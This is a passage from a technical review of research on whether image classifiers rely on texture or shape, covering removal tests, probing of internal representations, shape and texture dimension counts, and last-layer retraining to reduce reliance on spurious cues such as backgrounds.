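The choice of photographs probably understates the importance of texture, because most were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently and the 16 categories are broad. When Burgert and colleagues ran the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include many similar breeds and species, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 24 per cent without local shape. In 88 per cent of classes, it still lost more accuracy without local shape than without texture. Corn, zebras, guacamole and stone walls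 were among the classes where removing local shape reduced accuracy unusually little.

### How preference and reliance come apart

A network can classify by texture whenever texture and shape conflict, yet lose more accuracy when shape is removed than when texture is. Suppose a network tells cats from elephants by adding a shape score and a texture score, with positive scores favouring "cat" and negative scores favouring "elephant". Every cat photograph has a shape score of 2. The texture score is 3 in the four photographs out of ten where the coat is clearly visible, and 0 in the other six, where the animal is too far away. Elephant photographs have the same scores with a minus sign.

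| Picture | Shape | Texture | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, coat visible | 2 | 3 | 5 | cat |
| Cat, coat not visible | 2 | 0 | 2 | cat |
| Cat's outline with elephant skin | 2 | −3 | −1 | elephant |
| Cat, coat visible, shape removed | 0 | 3 | 3 | cat |
| Cat, coat not visible, shape removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | a guess |
| Cat, texture removed | 2 | 0 | 2 | cat |

The network classifies every ordinary photograph correctly. Its shape bias on conflict images is zero, because it follows texture where texture is visible, and style transfer makes texture clear in all of these images. Removing texture from the photographs doesn't reduce its accuracy, because shape is always available. Removing shape reduces its accuracy to 70 per cent, because it has to guess on the six photographs in ten where texture isn't clear, and half of those guesses are right.

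Tests that remove one cue at a time can miss a network's reliance on cues that substitute for each other. If the coat were visible in all ten photographs, the network could lose either cue without making a mistake, and the test would show no reliance on either. Burgert and colleagues partly addressed this by removing two cues together from everyday photographs. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse when only texture remained, and very poorly when only colour remained.

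Real networks and people can also have a strong preference for shape on conflict images but lose little accuracy when shuffling destroys local shape. People have the strongest preference for shape and lose less accuracy than any of the tested networks. CLIP's encoder also prefers shape to texture, unlike the standard ResNet-50, and loses 24 per cent of its accuracy to the shuffling, compared with 72 per cent for ResNet-50. A small loss therefore doesn't mean that shape is unimportant to the person or network. People may recognise a dog in a shuffled image from other cues, or they may still recover its shape from the pieces.

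Preference and reliance can also change together. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary photographs while making it imitate a network trained on data from event cameras. These cameras record only changes in brightness, so edges stand out in their data more reliably than surface patterns. The resulting network had a higher shape bias than an ordinary ResNet-34, and its accuracy fell faster as the researchers cut the images into smaller squares and shuffled them. They still call the two tests "complementary rather than interchangeable", and describe their result as a shift in preference, not a strict reduction in reliance on texture.

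### Photographs, medical images and aerial images

Removal tests don't require an object with a recognisable outline, so they work on pictures for which a conflict image would make no sense. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five datasets from each of three fields: everyday photographs, medical images, and remote sensing (pictures of the ground from above). Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled the results:

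retained accuracy = (accuracy after removal − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

If a task has two equally common classes and accuracy falls from 90 to 50 per cent, the score is zero, because guessing would also achieve 50 per cent. Dividing 50 by 90 without correcting for guessing would give a score of 56 per cent.

On everyday photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy the most, while removing texture or colour had little effect. Medical networks depended much more on colour. Grayscale conversion substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets, which included skin lesions, blood cells and tissue samples, but made no difference to chest X-rays, which are already grayscale. Smoothing the texture moderately reduced accuracy on blood cells and tissue. In remote sensing, removing texture greatly reduced accuracy on all five datasets, and colour mattered too. Fields and residential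 areas have distinctive surface patterns but no standard outline, so texture is plausibly a core feature of that task.

How much a network relied on a cue also depended on its earlier training. Remote-sensing networks pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 20 per cent less when texture or colour was removed than networks trained from scratch.

None of these losses shows whether the removed cue is a core feature or a shortcut. The colour of a tissue sample can reflect disease or how a laboratory stained the slide, and a grayscale test would produce a large loss in either case. Telling them apart requires images in which the stain and the disease vary independently.

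### How much each removal destroys

Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape remained after each alteration. They estimated texture from fine local variation in brightness, and shape from how well edges matched those in the original. By these measures, bilateral filtering left 52 per cent of the texture and 80 per cent of the shape, while shuffling on a 6 × 6 grid left all of the texture and only 18 per cent of the shape. Because the removals were so unequal, a network might lose more from shuffling simply because it is the stronger alteration.

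Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the removals on a common scale. They point out that shifting a picture sideways by five pixels greatly lowers the edge-based scores, although the object remains perfectly recognisable. What matters for a fair comparison, on their view, is how much information about the category each alteration destroys. They therefore computed hand-designed statistics for each image and found the combinations that best separate the 16 categories in unaltered photographs. In that space they calculated *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

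1 − *J*(altered) / *J*(unaltered).

If an alteration reduces *J* from 4 to 3, the index is 0.25. The researchers then varied the strength of both alterations and compared each network's accuracy under the two at equal index values. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy when texture was removed than when shape was removed, which is the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

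Calibration alone does not explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also used different alterations. They removed texture with Gaussian blur, which softens outlines as well as surfaces. They replaced patch shuffling with grid distortion, which warps the picture smoothly, without seams. Even before calibration, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion at the representative settings. ResNet-50 kept 64 per cent of its accuracy after blurring and 72 per cent after distortion.

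The index measures only the information that its hand-designed statistics capture, and a network may use other information. The researchers also fitted the separating space to the same 800 photographs that supply the unaltered baseline, which probably makes that baseline too favourable. They accept that their conclusion depends on the alterations, networks, images and statistics they chose. Their criticism of unequal removals is still correct, and it applies to any comparison of the drops caused by different operations.

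### The case for an architectural bias

Kayyam criticises both kinds of test in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, arguing that conflict images put texture where it doesn't belong and that removal tests leave part of the cue they are supposed to remove. In an experiment with the striped squares and dotted circles described earlier, Kayyam applied both methods to the same networks, testing them on pictures with the pairing of shape and texture reversed, with texture only, and with shape only.

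The networks that had followed texture when the two cues conflicted were also more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone. One variant, a convolutional network that keeps only some of its activations, did better on shape in both tests. That advantage disappeared when Kayyam tested the network on textured versions of two standard sets of small images, one of digits and one of clothing.

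This is good evidence that preference and reliance can coincide on simple images, but weaker evidence about convolution. In the texture-only test, Kayyam filled the entire picture with texture to avoid revealing any shape, so the networks received more texture than they had in training. Kayyam finds a similar fault in the original conflict images.

Wolff and Wolff also got a different result when they controlled the size of each cue. They trained a ResNet-18, another convolutional network, on pairs of simple features chosen from three shapes, three textures and four colours. The network relied on whichever feature covered more pixels, and this switched when the researchers swapped the sizes. At equal sizes, they found no bias toward any kind of feature. A strong texture bias should have appeared here if convolution alone produced one. Their shapes were simple, though, and a network could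 have told a triangle from a square by a single corner.

### Sensitivity to the arrangement of parts

The visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues, in which the same pieces form two different animals, avoid both conflict and removal.

ResNet-50 correctly classified both animals in only 17 per cent of the 72 pairs. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, did so for 61 per cent, and the best networks approached the human score. Doshi and colleagues then restricted DINOv2's attention to test what this ability depends on. The score fell sharply when each patch of the image could draw only on its close neighbours, especially when this restriction was applied in the middle layers, but it barely changed when each patch could draw only on more distant ones. The network's sensitivity to arrangement therefore depends on combining information from distant parts of the image.

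The anagram score also predicts some practical weaknesses better than shape bias does. Across the 86 networks, its correlation with a measure of reliance on the object over the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. Its correlation with robustness to noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62. These correlations compare networks that were already trained, so they don't establish that training a network to solve anagrams would make it rely less on backgrounds.

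Anagram tests measure an ability that a network may not need for recognising everyday photographs. When Burgert and colleagues cut photographs into nine large squares and rearranged them, the standard ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy, so it could recognise most of the objects without the correct overall arrangement. People kept 97 per cent, even though they are very good at anagrams.

### Where the definition of shape decides the answer

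The experiments agree that standard convolutional networks often follow texture in the original conflict images, but much less when the background is white. They also agree that these networks make little use of the overall arrangement of an object's parts, although cutting those parts into small pieces sharply reduces accuracy.

Whether this amounts to a texture bias depends on what counts as shape. Burgert and colleagues include the contours of parts, so by their definition a network that needs an intact ear or wheel relies on shape. In *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam counts only the relations between parts as genuine shape, and treats the same behaviour as a response to local fragments. This difference in definition is part of why the two papers reach opposite conclusions.

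Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, propose asking whether a network uses local or global features, a distinction that only partly matches the one between texture and shape. They found that convolutional networks don't use global shape to recognise objects, but can learn to use combinations of features spread across an image when the task requires it. By this distinction, the standard ResNet-50 uses mostly local features, whether one calls them texture or shape.

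That still leaves open what the network responds to within a fragment. A piece of a cat's ear contains both an edge and some fur. Shuffling breaks up contours but also any surface pattern wider than a square, and blurring weakens fur but also fine contours. Kim and colleagues raise a related objection, that Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for low-level texture cues. No alteration in these studies removes all the fur from a fragment the size of an ear while leaving the edge untouched.

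## What can be read from the layers of a texture-biased network

Changing an image shows whether a cue affects a network's answer, but not how the network computed it. A network that labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant" may have lost the cat's outline in an early layer, or kept it almost to the end and then given it little weight. Hermann and colleagues used linear probes to look for the outline in two networks trained on central crops of ImageNet photographs. The ResNet-50's labels matched the shape in 15.7 per cent of the conflict images and the texture in 44.9 per cent. The AlexNet's labels matched the shape in 19.3 per cent and the texture in 32.1 per cent.

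The researchers trained two probes on each layer they tested, one to predict the shape category of a conflict image and the other to predict its texture category. With 16 categories, chance accuracy was 6.25 per cent. Probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer predicted shape with 77.9 per cent accuracy and texture with 65.6 per cent. Probes on the last block of ResNet-50 predicted shape with 66.2 per cent accuracy and texture with 80.9 per cent. Both networks therefore encoded much more about shape than their answers reflected.

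Shape became harder to recover towards the output. In AlexNet, the shape probe's accuracy fell through the fully connected layers that follow the convolutions, while the texture probe's rose. In ResNet-50, shape accuracy fell at the pooling step. Some loss is expected there, because pooling averages each filter's responses over all positions in the image, which discards the arrangement of an object's parts. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove shape information.

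The comparison between shape and texture is less secure than the finding that the network encodes both. For each test, the researchers held back some of the outlines and some of the texture images. The sizes of the training and test sets (about 716 and 483 pictures) suggest that they tested on every picture with a held-back outline or texture image. If so, about three quarters of the test pictures had an outline that also appeared, with a different texture, in the shape probe's training set, but only about one in six had a texture image that appeared in the texture probe's training set. AlexNet's apparent advantage for shape may partly be due to the shape test being easier.

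Some textures in the conflict images contain pieces of outline, as examples from Kim and colleagues show. This is a problem for probes too, because a texture probe may sometimes be detecting shape. But even when Hermann and colleagues trained a BagNet limited to 17-pixel squares directly on these images, it learned to classify them less accurately by shape than by texture. This suggests that the shape labels depend on more than small patches.

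A probe can easily recover a cue that is not prominent in the representation. For each image, Hermann and colleagues found the five conflict images with the closest representations in another ResNet-50. A vote among these neighbours matched the image's texture in 60.5 per cent of cases and its shape in 4.3 per cent. A linear probe can pick out a small component of the activations and ignore the rest, whereas the distance between two representations depends on all the activations.

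### Counting shape and texture dimensions

A probe's accuracy doesn't indicate how much of a layer responds to shape. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tried to estimate this from the behaviour of individual neurons, meaning the single entries in a layer's list of activations. Their method has three steps:

1. Take photographs of single objects from PASCAL VOC 2012 and repaint each one in five different textures.
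2. Form two kinds of pairs. A shape pair is the same photograph in two textures. A texture pair is two photographs from different categories in the same texture.
3. For each neuron, compute the correlation ρ between its activations for the first and second pictures, across many pairs of one kind.

If a neuron responds to shape alone, its two activations should agree across shape pairs and be unrelated across texture pairs. The researchers relate this agreement to mutual information (MI), the amount that one value reveals about another. If the neuron's activations follow a normal distribution, then

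MI ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²).

For ρ = 0.6, the bound is −½ ln(0.64), or about 0.22 nats (0.32 bits). For ρ = 0.9 it is 0.83 nats (1.2 bits), and for ρ = 0 it is zero. Many networks set negative values to zero, so real activations are not exactly normal. The bound is therefore mainly a reason to treat correlation as a measure of shared information.

The correlations then have to become a number of dimensions. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, give the conversion most plainly. Let *s* be the average correlation over all neurons for shape pairs and *t* the average for texture pairs. A third, "residual" category stands for everything else and has a fixed score of 1. The share of the layer assigned to shape is

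e^*s* / (e^*s* + e^*t* + e^1),

and the share for texture has e^*t* on top instead. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives the count.

Islam and colleagues estimated that ResNet-50's last block, which has 2,048 filters, had 349 shape dimensions and 692 texture dimensions. When the network was trained on Stylized-ImageNet, whose textures do not indicate the class, the estimates were 536 shape dimensions and 477 texture dimensions. BagNets, which cannot use extended shapes, had fewer shape dimensions (276 to 284) and more texture dimensions (825 to 841) than the ordinary ResNet-50.

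These numbers are shares of a layer, not counts of identified neurons. Even if neither kind of pair produced any correlation, the formula would assign 434 dimensions to shape and 434 to texture. By the same formula, the ordinary ResNet-50's 349 shape dimensions and 692 texture dimensions correspond to average correlations of about −0.06 and 0.62. The shape value is probably slightly negative because the two pictures in a shape pair never have the same texture, so neurons that follow texture tend to respond differently to them. Training on stylized images changes the averages to about 0.34 for shape and 0.23 for texture, and this large shift towards shape is more informative than either count. Islam and colleagues accept that the absolute numbers depend on their choice of baseline and formula, but argue that comparisons between networks are still valid.

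The estimates for AlexNet support the earlier probing results, although the two methods are quite different. Both show that shape becomes less prominent just before the output. The shape share rises from 17.0 per cent in the first layer to 21.7 per cent after the last convolution, then falls to 18.0 per cent in the second fully connected layer. The texture share rises from 23.8 to 30.6 per cent over those final layers.

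Oliveira and colleagues applied the measure to 624 networks trained on ImageNet, including vision transformers. The number of shape dimensions as a proportion of shape and texture dimensions combined correlated with shape bias on the conflict images (0.66). Internal representations and behaviour are clearly related, but more than half of the variation in shape bias is unexplained. Networks with more shape dimensions also had fewer texture dimensions (a correlation of −0.91), which Oliveira and colleagues interpret as competition between the two. Some of this trade-off comes from the method, because the shares must add up to 100 per cent and shape pairs always differ in texture.

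### Outlines without labels

Islam and colleagues also tested how much of an object's silhouette they could recover from a network's activations. They froze the network and trained a small read-out module of one or three convolutional layers on those activations. One version of the module marked which pixels belonged to any object, and another also assigned each pixel to a category. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the area of their union, averaged over the classes and expressed as a percentage.

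The table shows the one-layer module's results for each stage of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, next to the estimated shares of shape and texture dimensions.

| Stage | Shape share | Texture share | Object mask | Category mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 42.2 | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 40.2 | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 39.5 | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 15.3 | 37.9 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 33.8 | 70.6 | 50.9 |

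The object's location is about as easy to recover from the fourth stage as from the fifth, but its category is much easier to recover from the fifth. Early stages contain information that the last one lacks, since a module given all five stages together scored 77.3 on object masks. The last stage of an untrained network scored 48.0 on object masks and 6.1 on category masks, so training contributes little to the low scores in the first two stages.

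Most of this information appears early in training. After 10 of 90 passes through ImageNet, the object-mask score was 77.1, compared with 79.4 at the end. Islam and colleagues describe this as 97 per cent of the final score. The three-layer module scored 58.0 on an untrained network, so about 89 per cent of the improvement came in the first 10 passes. The category-mask score rose more gradually, from 52.9 after 10 passes to 60.0 at the end.

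A module could produce a good mask of an animal even if the network doesn't encode shape, by marking every patch that looks like fur. The ImageNet network's object-mask score was only 45.7 on pictures with replaced textures, compared with at least 70.6 on ordinary photographs. The network trained on stylized images scored 60.3 on the pictures with replaced textures. Much of what the module recovered from the ImageNet network therefore seems to have depended on familiar textures.

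The module could not recover whole labelled objects even from the network trained on stylized images. That network's category-mask score on the repainted pictures was 26.4, less than half its object-mask score. In one example, the network correctly classified a repainted bird, but the module recovered only part of the silhouette and labelled only some of its pixels "bird". A correct shape label can evidently come from part of an object. A larger module might have recovered more, so this does not prove that the rest of the outline was missing from the network's layers.

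*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trains linear probes on ordinary photographs to predict whether each image patch belongs to the foreground. Its central test applies the same probes, without further training, to images with randomly replaced textures. A probe that relies on texture should fail on these images. As a baseline, the researchers also calculate how well a method with no sensitivity to shape could do by separating the regions by texture and choosing the foreground by its size and position.

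Besides reading the activations, Islam and colleagues removed the neurons with the strongest shape or texture correlations. The table gives category-mask scores.

| Neurons removed | ImageNet training | Stylized training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9 | 53.7 |
| 300 shape neurons | 38.0 | 25.8 |
| 300 texture neurons | 37.6 | 27.9 |
| 300 residual neurons | 40.0 | 30.1 |

They conclude that the network with stylized training relies more on its shape neurons. However, removing residual neurons also lowered that network's score about twice as much as the ImageNet network's. The comparison may also have used different read-out modules, because the starting scores match those reported for a one-layer module on the ImageNet network and a three-layer module on the other. Most importantly, the removal changed only the read-out module's input, not the network's own classification, so it could not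 measure how much that classification relied on shape.

### When an easy feature suppresses a harder one

In Hermann and colleagues' experiment, a feature remained easy to recover although the network made little use of it. But Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that training can also make a useful feature harder to recover. They used generated images in which they could control the relation between shape, texture and colour.

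Probes could recover colour, shape and texture from an untrained AlexNet, colour most accurately and texture least. When the researchers trained the network to name one property, that property became easier to recover unless accuracy was already at the maximum. The other two became harder to recover but stayed above chance. The researchers then paired two properties perfectly, so that, for example, every triangle was red and either colour or shape was enough for the task. The network mainly learned colour when it was paired with shape, and shape when it was paired with texture. In some layers, the other property was harder to recover than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

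Here the networks favored shape over texture, whereas ImageNet networks favor texture on conflict images. The textures were artificial patterns, and the researchers did not crop the training images. Cropping had contributed to the texture bias on ImageNet. Which feature is easy therefore depends on the images and how they are presented to the network. In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, the favored feature was the one that had been easier to recover from the untrained network.

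Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would rely more on an easy feature than on a more predictive one. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first half of the list, but the hard feature depended on a combination of values in the second half that no linear layer can extract. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. They measured reliance on each feature using test inputs in which only that feature predicted the label. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80 per cent of the time.

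The probes could recover the easy feature fairly accurately even when it was useless for the task, but they could reliably recover the hard feature only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes did little better on the hard feature. A successful probe for an easy feature is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. Success is better evidence when the feature is hard to compute, because a network is unlikely to compute a complicated combination by accident.

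On Navon figures, probes recovered both the large and the small letters from an untrained AlexNet's last convolutional layer with more than 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing. Hermann and colleagues reported no untrained baseline for the conflict images, so ImageNet training may account for only part of the 77.9 per cent accuracy on shape.

### Features that take up little of the variance

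A network can also learn two features equally well yet represent one much more strongly than the other. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Neither output could substitute for the other, and the networks learned to report both features perfectly on new inputs.

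In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. They predicted the activations from the feature's value, divided the remaining squared error by the total variance, and subtracted the result from 1. They report that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent.

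Methods that find the largest patterns in a representation can therefore miss the hard feature. For example, principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. In one of these networks, a plot of the first two components showed two clusters, defined entirely by the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature began to recover only when they kept at least four components.

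The researchers confirmed that the network used the small signal by adding or subtracting multiples of each feature's difference-of-means direction. This reversed the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the other, except when the change was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change than reversing those about the other feature, so the hard feature's low variance did not make it less important to the output.

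Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap. A hard feature can also be computed in several ways, which spreads its signal over more directions. There is no simple correction for the bias because it varies between networks and tasks. In networks that learned to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, colour explained the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape explained the most in ResNets, even though both learned colour first and shape last. When each image contained three objects and the questions were different, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in both kinds of network.

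Sparse autoencoders are probably subject to the same bias, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, because they are trained to minimise squared error when reconstructing activations. If a feature explains 5 per cent of the variance, an autoencoder could reproduce the other 95 per cent and omit that feature. A linear probe trained with the right labels would still detect it.

### Texture in convolutional networks and transformers

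Comparisons between networks often use distances between representations, so the results depend on whichever features dominate those representations. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) uses such distances to compare VGG-19, a convolutional network, and three transformers: CLIP's image encoder, DINOv2, and iGPT, which generates images.

They started with 5,640 photographs of textures and made three synthetic versions of each. The most detailed version matched the correlations between VGG-19's filters, the next matched statistics of a greyscale image, and the simplest was a pattern of black and white squares. To compare two versions, they found each image's nearest neighbour in one version and checked how close the corresponding two images were in the other. On their plots, 1 means the neighbours match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

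The photographs and the two more detailed versions scored at least 0.9 with one another in the transformers, whereas the best score between any two versions in VGG-19 was only about 0.1. The transformers also gave similar results for which textures were alike, and VGG-19's results were closer to theirs only for natural textures and objects.

De Paolis and colleagues then showed 51 people three textures for a fifth of a second and asked which was the odd one out. People easily distinguished the black and white patterns but found the other versions harder to tell apart. Their accuracy correlated strongly with the neighbour scores from all three transformers, but not significantly with those from VGG-19. Each correlation was calculated from only six pairs of texture types.

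The researchers think attention explains the difference, since the three transformers use it and VGG-19 doesn't. But they tested only one convolutional network, though they expect others to resemble it, and the transformers were also trained differently from VGG-19. How they extracted the representations may also matter. They averaged the transformers' activations over all image patches, which removes information about position, but they describe no such averaging for VGG-19. If they compared its activations position by position, two pictures of the same texture with different layouts would appear unrelated, even if VGG-19 encoded the texture well.

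## Retraining parts of a network to separate learning from use

Probes suggest that a network can encode the right feature and still give it too little weight. Experimenters can test this more directly by retraining one part of the network and freezing the rest. If retraining only the final layer corrects the answers, the earlier layers already encoded what the task needed.

Kirichenko and colleagues first tried a simpler approach, removing the background from the Waterbirds test pictures. They took ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often bird and background matched. They then tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and on birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

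| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Grey test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey background only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained without any pictures of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and it misclassified most of its worst group. On grey backgrounds it did almost as well as the network trained on balanced pictures, so it could recognise the birds. The results were similar when the label was the background and the bird was the misleading cue. Under perfect correlation, worst-group accuracy was then 36.1 per cent with the birds present and 92.7 per cent without them.

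The last row makes it harder to use worst-group accuracy to measure shortcut learning. A network trained only on grey pictures could not have learned that water goes with waterbirds, yet it scored about as badly on ordinary pictures as the network trained at 95 per cent correlation. Some errors that people attribute to a learned shortcut may instead come from backgrounds that make the bird harder to recognise.

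Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's class score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Lowering the final layer's weight on the background should therefore be enough to remove the network's reliance on it, as in the two-number example at the start of the report.

### A new final layer

Their method, deep feature reweighting, changes only the final layer's weights:

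1. Train the network in the usual way on the unbalanced data.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze all the others.
3. Record the frozen network's representations of held-out examples, with equal numbers from every group.
4. Train a new final layer on these representations, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.

The researchers repeat the last step on ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights. They compare the results with group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds. Group DRO trains the whole network and gives extra weight to groups with high error, so it needs a group label for every training example. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent on Waterbirds and three other benchmarks.

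| Dataset and task | Misleading cue | Standard training | New final layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, kind of bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA, blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI, whether two sentences contradict | Words such as "never" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

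Average accuracy, weighted by the make-up of the training set, fell on all four datasets because the models stopped relying on a cue that usually works. On Waterbirds, for example, it fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent.

Group DRO seems to work mainly through the final layer. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the final layers of networks that had been trained either normally or with group DRO. On Waterbirds, the standard network's worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8 to 91.1 per cent, while the group DRO network's went from 90.6 to 90.0. If group DRO had produced a much better representation of the bird, its network should have stayed ahead.

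The balanced data matter more than the two-stage procedure. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain earlier reports that retraining the final layer helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. They varied the ratio of rare to common groups in both stages and found significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. A final layer retrained at a given ratio also scored much like a whole network trained at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. This supports the claim about features, because retraining one layer on balanced data gives most of the benefit of training the whole network on such data.

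The results on ImageNet were more mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new final layer for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, using nine broad classes. With the layer trained on ordinary photographs, the network correctly classified 92 per cent of objects on a black background and 86 per cent on randomly chosen backgrounds. Training the layer on pictures with shuffled backgrounds improved both figures and only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs.

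Texture bias was harder to correct. Training a new final layer on Stylized-ImageNet raised shape bias from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0 to 65.1 per cent. Training the whole network on those images raised shape bias to 81.4 per cent. The final layer can use only the information that reaches it, and Hermann and colleagues' probing experiments found that shape became harder to recover at the pooling step just before that layer. Much of ResNet-50's texture bias therefore probably arises before the final layer.

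### Features the network already had

Good results on Waterbirds depend heavily on ImageNet pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a final layer to balanced data, and got 88.2 per cent accuracy in the worst group. Training the rest of the network on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9. With ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network whose larger pretraining set includes many of the same kinds of bird, accuracy was 94.0 per cent without that training and 94.3 with it. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning, because a pretrained network may already recognise the birds. Training on the task made more difference on their other image datasets (CelebA, satellite images and chest X-rays).

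Kirichenko and colleagues avoided the problem in another experiment by starting from random weights. They used "Dominoes", pictures made of two stacked images. The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is very easy to classify. The bottom half determines the label and is a 7 or a 9 in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. The top half agreed with the label in 95, 99 or 100 per cent of training pictures.

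At 100 per cent correlation, the networks relied entirely on the digit in the top half and scored 0 per cent on the worst group. Replacing the top half with black is a poor test of what else they had learned, because a black rectangle looks more like a 1 than a 0. The researchers instead trained a classifier on the networks' final representation, using balanced pictures. At 95 and 99 per cent correlation, it identified the bottom half nearly as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone. At 100 per cent, it still did well when the bottom half showed digits or clothes, but much less well when it showed cars or trucks.

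A network can achieve some of that success without having learned anything about the bottom half. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone and then fitted a final layer to the full pictures. Although the earlier layers had never been trained on images of clothing, these networks separated coats from dresses with 92.1 per cent accuracy, about the same as the networks trained on both halves at 100 per cent correlation. On cars and trucks the control scored 61.4 per cent, and again the networks trained on both halves were no better. They clearly beat the control only on 7s and 9s, by 99 per cent to 92. So under perfect correlation, only one of the three versions gives good evidence that a network learned a core feature it didn't use.

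This largely reconciles the paper with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that an easy feature can make an equally predictive one harder to recover. In that experiment the two features always agreed, so training never penalised the network for using only the easy one. If the easy feature is wrong on even one training example in a hundred, training does penalise the network for relying on it alone.

*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) shows how selective the loss can be. Du combined photographs of cars, trucks, cats and dogs with handwritten digits, so that each digit narrowed the answer to one vehicle and one animal. In training, for example, a 1 always came with a car or a cat. The network therefore needed the photograph only to tell vehicles from animals. In test pictures, where any digit could accompany any photograph, it made that distinction correctly 96.8 per cent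 of the time, but it labelled 99 per cent of dogs with a 1 as cats.

Training a new final layer on data without the link raised the overall accuracy of Du's network from 49.2 to 68.1 per cent. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 87.8 per cent. When the retrained network placed a picture in the right broad category, it chose the right animal or vehicle about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The last representation largely lacked the distinction between cats and dogs, which the network had not needed in training because it could use the digit.

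Label errors can also cause a core feature to lose out. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a two-layer linear network that predicts a number from a core feature and a spurious one. Let σ(core) be the size of the random error in the label given the core feature, and σ(spurious) the size of the random error in the spurious feature given the label. Training error is lowest when the share of weight on the core feature is

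σ(spurious)² / (σ(core)² + σ(spurious)²).

The core feature gets four fifths of the weight if the spurious feature is twice as noisy, and one fifth if the core feature is twice as noisy. In the second case, a new final layer would have to magnify the core feature fivefold, which would also magnify the spurious feature wherever the same activations carry both.

Waterbirds is a favourable case, because its labels are treated as correct and 5 per cent of its backgrounds do not match the bird. Ye and colleagues made it less favourable by adding wrong labels. Training on Waterbirds before fitting the final layer improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points over the original ImageNet features when no wrong labels were added, but reduced it by 5.5 points when 10 per cent of labels were wrong. The training had evidently damaged some of the network's original features, since freezing a quarter of them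 beforehand raised the final score from 87.6 to 92.4 per cent.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) adds that the misleading cues in the usual benchmarks are much simpler than the core features. On these benchmarks, retraining the final layer works by shifting weight away from the neurons that carry the cue. In synthetic tasks where the cue was about as complex as the core feature, the same neurons sometimes carried both. A very easy cue that correlates perfectly with the label can prevent a network from learning the core feature.

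### Coloured patches in skin images

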